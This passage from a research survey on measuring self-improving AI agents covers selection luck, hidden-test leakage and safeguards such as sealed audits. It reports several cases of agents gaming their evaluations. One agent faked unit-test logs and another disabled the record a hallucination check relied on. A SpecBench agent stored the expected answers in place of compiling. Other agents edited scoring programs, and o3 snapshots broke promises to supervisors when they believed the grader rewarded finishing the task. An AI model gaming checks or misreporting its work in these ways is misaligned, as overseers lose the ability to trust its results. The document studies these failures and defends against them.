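| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. Improvers from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, had a median imp@50 of 0.0. The evolved improvers had added features useful in any domain, such as a record of how each version performed and a memory of past failures. One entry in this memory described version 55 as too harsh in judging papers and version 64 as more balanced but less accurate, and included a plan to combine them.

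This is the best evidence so far that an agent can learn to improve itself in a way that carries over to other tasks. But the starting score in maths grading was also zero because of the answer format, so part of the 0.630 comes from fixing that problem. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Experience seems to have helped them early on without raising the score they eventually reached.

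Another test started with a human-designed grader, so there was no format problem to fix. The grader's accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

The agents could not edit the tasks, the evaluator, the underlying model or the number of rounds. The rule for choosing parents was also fixed, except in a preliminary experiment. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In the terms used earlier, this is bounded improvement with an editable improver. The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further by revising the evaluator during the search.

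### Letting the agent choose what to improve

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom by letting them edit their scaffold, build training data, retrain their own model and decide which of these to do. A separate controller holds the benchmarks and version records, which the agent can't edit. The controller accepts any update that runs, whether or not it helps, so benchmark scores don't determine which versions are kept.

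The experiments varied how much the agent was told. In the most open setting, it had to decide what to improve. In the next, it got a broad goal, such as better reasoning, but no benchmark results. In the most guided setting, it got a named benchmark and could ask for its score. Every run had ten rounds of up to three hours each.

The starting system was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, with a minimal scaffold. In the runs below, each accepted version made the next round of changes to itself without benchmark feedback. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, AIME 2026 has 30 competition maths problems, Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and the SimpleQA sample has 500 factual questions.

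| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Agent's own choice | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Tool use | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

Each goal led to a gain on at least one relevant benchmark, but every run also scored lower on at least one other, even though the instructions asked the agent to preserve its other abilities. The knowledge run gained 6.0 points on SimpleQA but lost 12.2 on GPQA Diamond, a loss that results from the target benchmark alone would not have shown.

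Some of the gains are too small to interpret. The tool-use run gained two tasks on Terminal-Bench, and the run in which the agent chose its own goal gained the equivalent of one problem on AIME. The tool-use run also improved more at competition maths than the reasoning run did, which suggests that chance plays a large part in a 30-problem test with one run per goal. The SimpleQA gain is more reliable because it was measured on 500 questions. A change to the scaffold first raised the score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its model, which raised the score to 88.0%.

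Feedback from a benchmark did not reliably raise the agent's score. The score fell to 65.6% on SimpleQA when that was the named target, but rose to 60.0% on AIME and 18.0% on Terminal-Bench when those were the targets.

Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the same starting system from outside. Neither was consistently better than the small model working on itself. But in the settings without benchmark feedback, the small model used 25 to 29 of its 30 hours, while Astra stopped after 4 to 7 hours and Sol after little more than one. The result may reflect how long each model worked more than its skill. The experiment also has no run in which the first version of the small model makes every change, so it can't show whether being updated made the agent better at making improvements.

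### Holding the base model fixed

An experiment that tests changes to an agent's scaffold has to keep the model inside the agent the same, because models are advancing very fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. An agent that always switched to the newest model could make useless changes to its scaffold for a year and still end up far more capable.

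The Polyglot results from Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine show how large this effect can be:

| Scaffold | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 14.2% | 35.6% |
| After 80 rounds | 30.7% | 36.8% |

Changing the model alone raised the score by 21.4 points, a larger gain than 80 rounds of self-modification produced. If developers had switched models during the run and compared only the first and last agents, they would have seen a rise from 14.2% to 36.8%. With the new model, however, the evolved scaffold added only 1.2 points.

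To avoid this mistake, developers can compare the first and last scaffolds using the same model, which isolates the effect of the agent's changes. They can then repeat the comparison with other models, as in the AIDE experiment, and include a newer one to see whether the changes will still be useful after an upgrade. When the agent retrains its own model, as in RSI-Env, the test also covers the new weights, but every run still has to start from the same model.

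Scores from different papers are not comparable because the experiments can use different models and start from different baselines. The Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench in its original run. When Wang and colleagues reran it with newer models, it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%.

### Trajectories, held-out tasks and equal budgets

In their July 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents as systems that turn experience into accumulated gains. They distinguish benchmarks that test the mechanism of improvement from those that test performance in a domain such as software engineering. For either kind, readers need the trajectory of the run, results on held-out tasks and a comparison at equal budgets, as well as the final score, to tell whether gains accumulated and what caused them.

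A trajectory lists every version of the agent, including those that failed, with its parent, changes and score. A curve of the best score so far leaves most of this out. With the full list, other researchers can count how many versions had a chance to score well by luck, see whether the final agent's score came from steady gains or one lucky jump, and calculate clade metaproductivity.

For paper decisions and maths grading, the Hyperagents experiments used 100 tasks for feedback and another 100 for choosing parent agents, and held out a final 100. The held-out score is a fair estimate only if researchers don't use it to choose a different agent.

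An equal budget can mean several things, and the choice affects the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its controls ran for the same number of rounds but had very different costs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and its rivals had the same number of test attempts but used different amounts of computing time. RSI-Env set equal time limits, but the time used varied. Reporting rounds, test attempts, computing time and money together lets readers compare systems on whichever measure they need.

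The evolved Darwin Gödel Machine agents make several attempts at a task and choose the best, and the better agents generally cost more to run. No published control gives the initial agent the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing between them, so some of the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% may come from spending more on each task.

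## How scores rise without capability under a fixed evaluator

A fixed benchmark scores all versions on the same scale, but scores can still rise while the agent's ability stays the same. The search may pick a version that scored well by chance. Repeated feedback may reveal what is on a hidden test. Or the agent may find a way to score well without doing the task properly.

### The best of many equal versions

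Suppose a search produces 80 versions of an agent, the same number as one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and none is better than the others. Each version tries 60 tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each one. On average, a version solves 30 tasks, a score of 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or 6.5 percentage points.

Let pₖ be the chance that a given version solves at least k tasks. The chance that at least one of the 80 does is 1 − (1 − pₖ)⁸⁰.

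| Tasks solved | Score | Chance for one version | Chance for the best of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 or more | 60% | 7.8% | 99.8% |
| 39 or more | 65% | 1.4% | 67% |
| 42 or more | 70% | 0.13% | 10% |
| 45 or more | 75% | 0.007% | 0.5% |

Adding up the last column for every k from 1 to 60 gives the expected number of tasks the best version solves, which is 39.3, or about 65.5%. Luck alone therefore adds 15.5 points. Doubling the number of versions would add only about 1.5 points more, but quadrupling the number of tasks would cut the gain from luck roughly in half.

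Developers can correct for this by rescoring the winner on fresh tasks, where it will score 50% on average. Rerunning it on the original 60 tasks is less reliable, because in practice a version may happen to suit those particular tasks. Developers should also score the starting agent on the fresh tasks, in case they are harder or easier than the old ones. They also have to avoid selecting again, because if they rescore the top five versions on 60 fresh tasks and report the best result, luck will add about 7.5 points.

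A search can find a better version even if that version's score drops on fresh tasks. Suppose the versions' true pass rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring of 80 versions will then score about 70% and have a true pass rate of about 57%. Most of its lead over the average is luck, but about 7 points are real improvement.

A bad candidate can also pass by luck when the judge is unreliable. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives the example of a judge that wrongly accepts a bad candidate a quarter of the time. If an agent can submit the same candidate three times and needs only one pass, the chance of a wrong acceptance rises to 37/64, or 58%. Requiring a majority of the three verdicts lowers it to 5/32, or 16%. Both figures assume that the judge's errors are independent, but a judge with a consistent blind spot will make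 the same mistake each time.

### Repeated use of a hidden test

Developers often accept or reject each change by running it on a test that the agent can't see, but the agent still learns a little about the test from every verdict. Lu shows this with an extreme case in which the hidden test is a single task, drawn at random from eight. There are eight candidates, and each can solve only a different one of the eight tasks, so every candidate's true pass rate is only 1 in 8. If the developers reuse the same test, each rejection rules out one task, and one candidate is certain to pass by the eighth try, even though the agent never sees the task.

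Larger tests leak information more slowly, and a standard argument bounds the resulting score inflation. Suppose a test has n tasks, drawn at random from all the tasks that matter, and the agent gets T rounds of accept-or-reject feedback.

1. Start with one version, chosen before anyone has used the test. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results strays from its true value, the chance that its score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
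2. Count the versions that the agent could submit. There is one possible version in the first round, two in the second (one for each verdict), four in the third, and so on. Over T rounds this makes 2ᵀ − 1.
3. Add up the risks. The chance that any of these scores is off by more than ε is below 2 × 2ᵀ × e^(−2nε²).
4. Set this equal to the acceptable risk δ and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2 × 2ᵀ / δ) / (2n)).

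With probability at least 1 − δ, no score in the run is off by more than ε. If the agent also makes random choices, the argument applies to each way those choices could turn out. The table gives the bound for 1,000 tasks and a 5% risk.

| Use of the test | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One version | 4.3 points |
| 20 versions, all chosen in advance | 5.8 points |
| 20 rounds of accept or reject | 9.4 points |
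| 100 rounds of accept or reject | 19.1 points |
| 20 rounds in which the agent learns its exact score | 26.6 points |

The increase from 5.8 to 9.4 points comes from letting each proposal depend on earlier verdicts. With 20 rounds of feedback, the test would need about 4,760 tasks to get back to 4.3 points. Reporting exact scores instead of verdicts is much worse because a test of 1,000 tasks has 1,001 possible scores, so the 2ᵀ in the formula becomes 1,001ᵀ.

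These are worst-case limits, and ordinary runs usually stay well inside them. For example, the gaps that Hu and Tang found with 256 problems were smaller than 8.5 points, which is the limit even when a test of that size is used only once. But an agent with no ability can still produce a sizeable error. Suppose an agent submits 21 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator accepts each set that gets at least half of them right. The agent keeps the accepted sets, reverses every answer in the rejected ones, and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will score about 54.7% on this test and 50% on any other.

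Research on reusable holdouts aims to keep a hidden test valid through more uses. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, is an early paper in this field. One method adds random noise to the test's answers and gives information about the hidden score only when it differs noticeably from the score on visible tasks. An agent that isn't overfitting then learns almost nothing about the hidden tasks, so the test stays valid for longer.

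Lu takes the more expensive route of using fresh tasks in every round. The old and new versions both try m new tasks, and the new one replaces the old only if its average lead is greater than

τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

Here τ is the smallest gain worth having, b is an allowance for any mismatch between the test and real use, and δ is the risk of wrongly accepting a new version in that round. The risks add up over all rounds, including those that end in a rejection. A total risk of 5% over 20 rounds leaves 0.25% for each. With 1,000 fresh tasks per round and both τ and b set to zero, a new version would have to lead by 10.9 points to be accepted, and the run would use 20,000 tasks.

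The rule is safe but would reject most modest improvements, because it allows for the largest possible variation in the results. If two versions differ on only a fifth of the tasks, an ordinary significance test with the same error rate would need a lead of about 4 points.

No statistical rule can determine b. Lu describes an evaluation that reports the largest possible gain on every task while real performance falls by the same amount. Adding tasks to this evaluation only makes its users more confident in the wrong conclusion.

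### Visible gains without real gains

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, which they reprint in *SpecBench* (2026), reports frequent mismatches of this kind. The researchers had agents using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 optimise code for 100 steps. They showed the agents one score during the search and withheld a second, more realistic one.

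- In KernelBench, agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score is the speed of the program alone. The hidden score is the speed of training whole models that use it. The study covered 43 tasks.
- In ALE-Bench, agents improve methods for problems such as scheduling and packing. The visible score comes from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set. The study covered 10 tasks.

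The visible score improved but the hidden one did not in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those in ALE-Bench. This happened with all three models, at rates that ranged from 70.5% to 84.0% on KernelBench and from 33.3% to 55.7% on ALE-Bench without any countermeasure.

The study uses "reward hacking" broadly to cover all of these cases. In ALE-Bench, it means overfitting to the visible test cases, much as happens when a hidden test is used repeatedly. In KernelBench, a program may really be faster but account for too little of the training to make a measurable difference. The rates are good evidence that the visible score is misleading, but they don't show how often an agent exploited a flaw.

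Longer searches made the mismatch worse. According to the abstract, the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. In the main text, these figures are the difference between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one. The two descriptions agree if every task with a real gain also had a visible gain. Chance may explain part of the rise, since even a tiny visible speed-up counts, and the best of 100 timings is more likely to show one than the best of 10. But the difference would not have grown if the extra steps had mostly produced real gains.

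Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents could correct themselves. At certain steps, the model reviewed the history of its changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it flagged exploitation, later prompts included that warning. The scoring method and selection rule stayed the same.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
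| With a 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| With a 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| With a 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new visible record | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A 15% chance of review helps on KernelBench but 10% and 20% do not, which is hard to explain, so that result needs repeating. Reviewing each new record makes more sense, because exploits are most likely when the score suddenly improves. Doing so cut the rate by 19 points on KernelBench but raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. Self-criticism is a weak remedy if the search still rewards whatever raises the visible score.

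### Tests that cover parts but not the whole

SpecBench asks agents to build 30 complete programs, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. Agents passed nearly all visible tests on most tasks, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Individual runs varied a lot, and length explained only about a fifth of that variation.

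Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features could not share information.

The gap can also appear without gaming. If each feature of a program works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a test that combines three features will pass only 73% of the time, which produces a 17-point gap. Zhao and colleagues also ran the tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. The standard test suite that guided its development contains only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

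Adding visible tests for combinations of features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to the difficulty of satisfying many conflicting demands at once.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination check

Agents produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes pretended to use a tool. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that one agent wrote a fake log of unit tests that had never run. It later read the log and concluded that its code had passed. The researchers then wrote a function to detect such hallucinations and ran the system for 150 rounds with the function's score as the goal.

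Some versions of the agent made real progress on reducing hallucination. Another still hallucinated but got a perfect score by disabling part of the record that the check needed to detect hallucinations, despite instructions to leave that part alone.

The researchers had hidden the check's code from the agent. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent without this precaution, but it didn't protect the check's input. The agent's own scaffold produced the logs that the check read, so the agent could change them without touching the evaluator. The researchers found the problem in the system's record of changes, which linked the perfect score to a specific edit. Separating the logging from the agent's editable code would have prevented this particular exploit.

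### Tampering with the evaluation pipeline

An agent that trains machine-learning models often works in a folder that also contains the program for scoring them. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often agents interfere with this setup. It distinguishes changing how the score is computed or reported from using held-out test data during training. The benchmark records every edit and which files the training program opens. When the scoring program is protected, the official score comes from a clean copy of that program outside the folder.

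They first ran a scripted attacker that always attempted both kinds of interference, with 40 runs on each of three tasks. The results were the same for both language models.

| Protection | Changing the score | Using held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| None | succeeded in 100% of runs | succeeded in 100% of runs |
| Scoring protected | 0% | 100% |
| Held-out data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

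Each protection stopped one kind of interference and did nothing about the other, so a developer needs both.

The researchers then gave agents an ordinary instruction to improve the score. When the scoring program was unprotected, the agents tampered with it in 50% of runs. The logs showed no attempts to use held-out data. When the scoring program was protected, successful tampering fell to zero, and the median run took about 25 to 31% longer.

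The 50% figure is weak evidence of how common tampering is in general. It pools two agent designs in equal numbers, so the same figure would result if one design always edited the scoring program and the other never did. Any edit to the scoring program counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The control runs produced no false alarms, but the control agent made no edits, so these runs did not test whether the detector would mistake a harmless edit for tampering. The two models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were also small and old by 2026 standards. Protecting the scoring program worked, which is a more useful result than the 50% figure.

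### Measuring whether a model aims at the grader

When a grader rewards what developers want, a model trying to please the grader behaves exactly like one trying to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs affect the model's behaviour.

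The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents report that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is

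R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f),

where R is how often the model uses style f. A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader.

For the measure to work, the documents must describe opposing preferences for the grader and the users. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that the others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please the users rather than the grader.

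To check whether the method could identify which party a model favours, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to favour the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison for the models trained to favour the grader and the leadership. On three of four sets of tasks, however, the model trained to favour users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, since the original model already tended to favour the grader. That is plausible, but it leaves the method less well tested for models that put users first.

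The main experiment used snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
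|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The tendency to side with the grader on questions of coding style also rose during training, while results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The later snapshots had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to documents about preferences in general.

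Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency. In a test of coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points in favour of the grader, while a version trained in a way that rewarded bypassing tests had a gap of 86. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than those specific exploits.

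The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Models also sometimes failed to recall the invented documents, so a small gap doesn't rule out reward-seeking. But the results matter for agents that retrain their own weights on a score, as in RSI-Env, because such training could strengthen reward-seeking along with the ability it is meant to improve. An agent that edits only its scaffold can still inherit reward-seeking from its model.

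### Visible score against hidden score

Developers can often tell the causes apart by plotting each version's hidden score (vertical axis) against its visible score (horizontal axis). A visible score is any score that has influenced the search, including one from a secret test that developers have used to accept changes. The hidden score must come from tasks that have not influenced the search, such as an audit that stays sealed until the run ends.

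| Cause | Pattern on the plot | On fresh tasks with the same grading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | points move up and to the right | the gain remains |
| Chance | a level cloud, with the winner at its right edge | the winner falls back into the cloud |
| Repeated use of one test | a slow, level drift to the right over many rounds | the drift disappears |
| Metric gaming | a move to the right, often sudden, with no rise or a fall | the gain usually remains |

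In the example with 80 equal versions, the cloud would centre on 50% on both axes, and the winner would lie at about 65% visible and 50% hidden. Adding visible tasks narrows the cloud and slows the drift from repeated use, but it does not fix a flaw in the grading.

SpecBench contains a clear case of gaming. On the C compiler task, one search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version stored the expected answers to the visible tests instead of compiling anything, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the later version. Fresh tests would expose stored answers immediately, but an agent that exploits the grading itself, as in the hallucination check, would keep its high score on fresh tasks until the developers changed the grading.

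Real runs can mix these patterns. On KernelBench, the gap widened over many steps, so gradual drift doesn't rule out gaming. Capability can also grow while a flaw inflates the visible score, and the points then rise less steeply than they should. In such cases, developers need the lineage to see which edit came before each change in direction.

Reward-seeking may not show up on the plot. If a model identifies the hidden tasks as a test, it may do what it predicts the grader will reward on both sets, and the scores will rise together. Detecting this requires hidden tasks that resemble ordinary use so closely that the model doesn't treat them as graded.

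## When agents write their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can get a high score by writing tests that its current program happens to pass, without exploiting anyone else's mistakes. If the agent has misunderstood a task, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents' scores on their own tests can differ from their real performance. The agents write programs that play Atari games, and revise each program together with its tests.

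### Ten rounds of editing a program and its tests

The experiment follows the approach of Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), in which a coding agent improves the written rules of a program instead of training a neural network. Each run starts with a weak game-playing program and a few tests. One round goes like this:

1. The model reads the current program, the tests, their results and any earlier accept-or-reject feedback.
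2. It submits a new program and new tests.
3. The new tests produce a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests passed.
4. In runs without protection, the new program and tests replace the old ones.

After ten rounds, the researchers measure "deployment truth", which is the program's average game score over 30 complete episodes that the agent never sees. This score does not affect which versions survive.

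Guo and colleagues call the mismatch between the two scores the verifier-deployment gap. It occurs when the self-score stays high while deployment truth is low, falls or fails to recover. The gap is a pattern rather than a single number because a pass rate and a game score have different units.

Seven models played five games. All 35 model-game pairs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of them scored below random play in the game itself. GPT-5.5's programs had a self-score of 1.00 in every game, although they scored nothing in Seaquest and lost every point in Pong.

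The count of 15 slightly overstates the problem. Six of these pairs scored −21.0 on Pong, the lowest possible score, but random play averages only −20.7. Without Pong, 9 of 28 pairs scored below random play. Still, none of the 35 pairs reached the human reference score for its game.

The hidden evaluation also changes how the games behave, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous action. An agent whose tests were accurate for the ordinary game could still fail the hidden evaluation, so some of the gap may come from these changes rather than from bad tests.

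### Failure to discover and failure to retain

An agent can end with a low score because it never found a good program, which Guo and colleagues call failure to discover, or because it found one and later edited it away, which they call failure to retain. To tell these apart, researchers have to record the score after every round.

In one unprotected run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to retain its gains. Its deployment truth in Breakout rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout, so the agent had no sign of either drop.

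Failure to retain is less common in ordinary software. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents extend software features over several stages, without telling them whether earlier stages had passed hidden tests. Of the runs that passed the tests for new behaviour at every stage, only 7.3% failed the final check of that behaviour across the whole feature. The main problem was that, after a failed stage, agents overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time. A likely reason that failure to retain is less common here is that a new software feature can leave most old code unchanged, while a change to how a paddle follows the ball affects the whole game.

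### Why stricter self-tests did not reliably help

One remedy is to restrict how the agent may change its tests. Guo and colleagues tried two rules in Breakout. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial baseline on the agent's tests. The table shows mean deployment truth over three runs, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst runs.

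| Model | No protection | Tests may only get stricter | Must beat a trivial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 |

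Each rule gave a lower average than no protection for four of the six models. With three runs and ranges this wide, the table doesn't show that the rules do harm, but it gives no reason to rely on them.

Neither rule checks the new program against the current one, which is the comparison that matters. An agent can add many strict tests for situations that rarely arise in the game. It can also replace a program that scores 18 with one that scores 7, and the new one will still beat a paddle that never moves.

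Self-written tests can also reject correct programs, and adding more tests of the same quality would make this worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone. Depending on the model, the suites rejected 13 to 84% of wrong programs, but they accepted a correct human-written program in only 30 to 56% of cases.

Broad coverage doesn't solve this either, because a test can address the right requirement but contain the wrong expected result. In FeatureArc, when an agent's checks addressed every stated requirement, the stage still failed the hidden tests 45% of the time.

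### The limit on internal evidence

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on any gate that accepts or rejects changes using only evidence the agent can see. Let P₊ be the distribution of that evidence when a candidate is at least as good as the current version, and P₋ its distribution when the candidate is worse. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

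The limit follows in a few steps:

1. Let A be the set of all evidence that leads the gate to accept.
2. The false-rejection rate is α = 1 − P₊(A).
3. The false-acceptance rate is β = P₋(A).
4. Adding them gives α + β = 1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A)].
5. The difference in brackets can't be greater than TV, so α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

With a distance of 0.2, the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to at least 0.8, so one of them must be at least 0.4. Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and they pass for 95% of good candidates and 75% of bad ones. A gate that accepts every candidate that passes will reject 5% of the good ones and accept 75% of the bad ones, so its error rates add up to the minimum of 0.8. Rejecting every candidate would eliminate false acceptances but raise the false rejection rate to 100%.

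This is a standard result in statistics. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* prove an equivalent version, Le Cam's lemma, and point out that the best rule, which accepts when the evidence is more probable under P₊ than under P₋, reaches the limit exactly.

The FeatureArc results show how weak such evidence can be. Agents ended on a passing self-test in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the last self-test passed in about 77% of successful stages and 70% of failed ones. A gate that accepted only after a passing self-test would therefore have α = 0.23 and β = 0.70, so α + β = 0.93. Some of the agents were built on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so this weakness is not limited to older models.

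If the distance is small, the limit implies that internal evidence is poor. It doesn't rule out good internal evidence in other cases, and Guo and colleagues did not measure the distance in their games. The agent can also increase the distance by collecting new evidence, but not by reasoning for longer about the same evidence. The limit doesn't prove that an external signal will help either, since a hidden test that produced the same results for good and bad candidates would add nothing.

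### When internal evidence is good enough

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) ran a small pilot that tested the same judging model on two kinds of task. In one, an agent edited a website to increase sign-ups by simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes brought none. A stronger model then judged the changes from the site's full text, without seeing the sign-ups. It accepted 4 of 10 changes that didn't help and rejected 3 of 8 that did, so its two error rates added up to about 0.78.

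In the other task, the agent had to meet a list of visible requirements, such as including an email field, and the judge made no errors. Its mistakes about sign-ups therefore came largely from missing evidence. A more capable judge might do somewhat better with the same text, but the site contained no information about how the simulated users would react.

An agent can sometimes get the missing evidence itself. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent revise both how it does its work and how it checks that work. The checker uses tools to inspect the results, for instance by reading a spreadsheet's cells instead of only its headings. It gets no benchmark scores or correct answers, but the task's requirements and the rules for accepting changes stay fixed.

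On 600 office-workflow tasks, the pass rate rose from 22.3% to 37.0%. Choosing the best of six attempts with the initial checker gave 31.2%, so more than half of that gain doesn't require self-modification. A search that used the benchmark's own scores reached 42.6%. The system also rejected 89.3% of the updates that made the agent's output worse. This is good evidence that internal checks can help when the agent can inspect the outcome. However, each run lasted only three rounds on a single task, and the checks still missed a shared misreading, in which the system treated a file's timestamp as a business date and chose a wrong answer.

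### The Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop

Guo and colleagues' own remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), leaves the agent free to write tests but takes away their power to decide what gets deployed. Each round has these steps:

1. Check that the candidate program and its tests are valid. If they aren't, reject them.
2. Run the agent's tests and record the self-score for later analysis.
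3. Score the current program and the candidate on the same hidden game instances. These are separate from the instances used for training, for self-tests and for measuring deployment truth.
4. Accept the candidate unless it scores clearly worse than the current program.
5. After a rejection, restore both the old program and the old tests.
6. Tell the agent only whether the candidate was accepted.

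Restoring the tests matters because the agent may have changed them to suit the rejected program. A one-bit answer also reveals much less about the hidden instances than an exact score would, as the bound for repeated testing shows.

"Clearly worse" means below the current score by more than a set slack. If b is the current program's audit score and c is the candidate's, the loop accepts when

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|),

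where δ_min is a fixed minimum slack and ρ is a fraction of the current score. Without slack, random variation in the audit would cause the loop to reject about half of all candidates that were exactly as good as the current program.

Slack also lets small losses accumulate, because each candidate is compared only with the latest accepted version. Suppose ρ is 10% and the starting score is 20. A candidate that scores 18 passes, then one that scores 16.2, and after ten such steps the score is about 7. Requiring candidates to stay close to the best score so far would prevent this.

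### How much the audit adds

In the Breakout experiment, all six models had higher average deployment truth with the sealed audit than with no protection. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, averaged 30.0 with the audit and 7.9 with no protection. But the conditions had different numbers of candidate programs, so extra search could account for part of the difference. Scores also varied very widely between runs. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 with the audit, but its best and worst runs were 52 points apart.

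A smaller trial compared no protection, the sealed audit, and a gate that used the agent's own tests but also restored the old program and tests after a rejection. Every condition had the same number of candidates. The numbers in brackets show how far the final score fell below the best score in the run.

| Model | No protection | Rollback on self-written tests | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 (5.8) | 16.4 (0.0) | 16.2 (1.4) |
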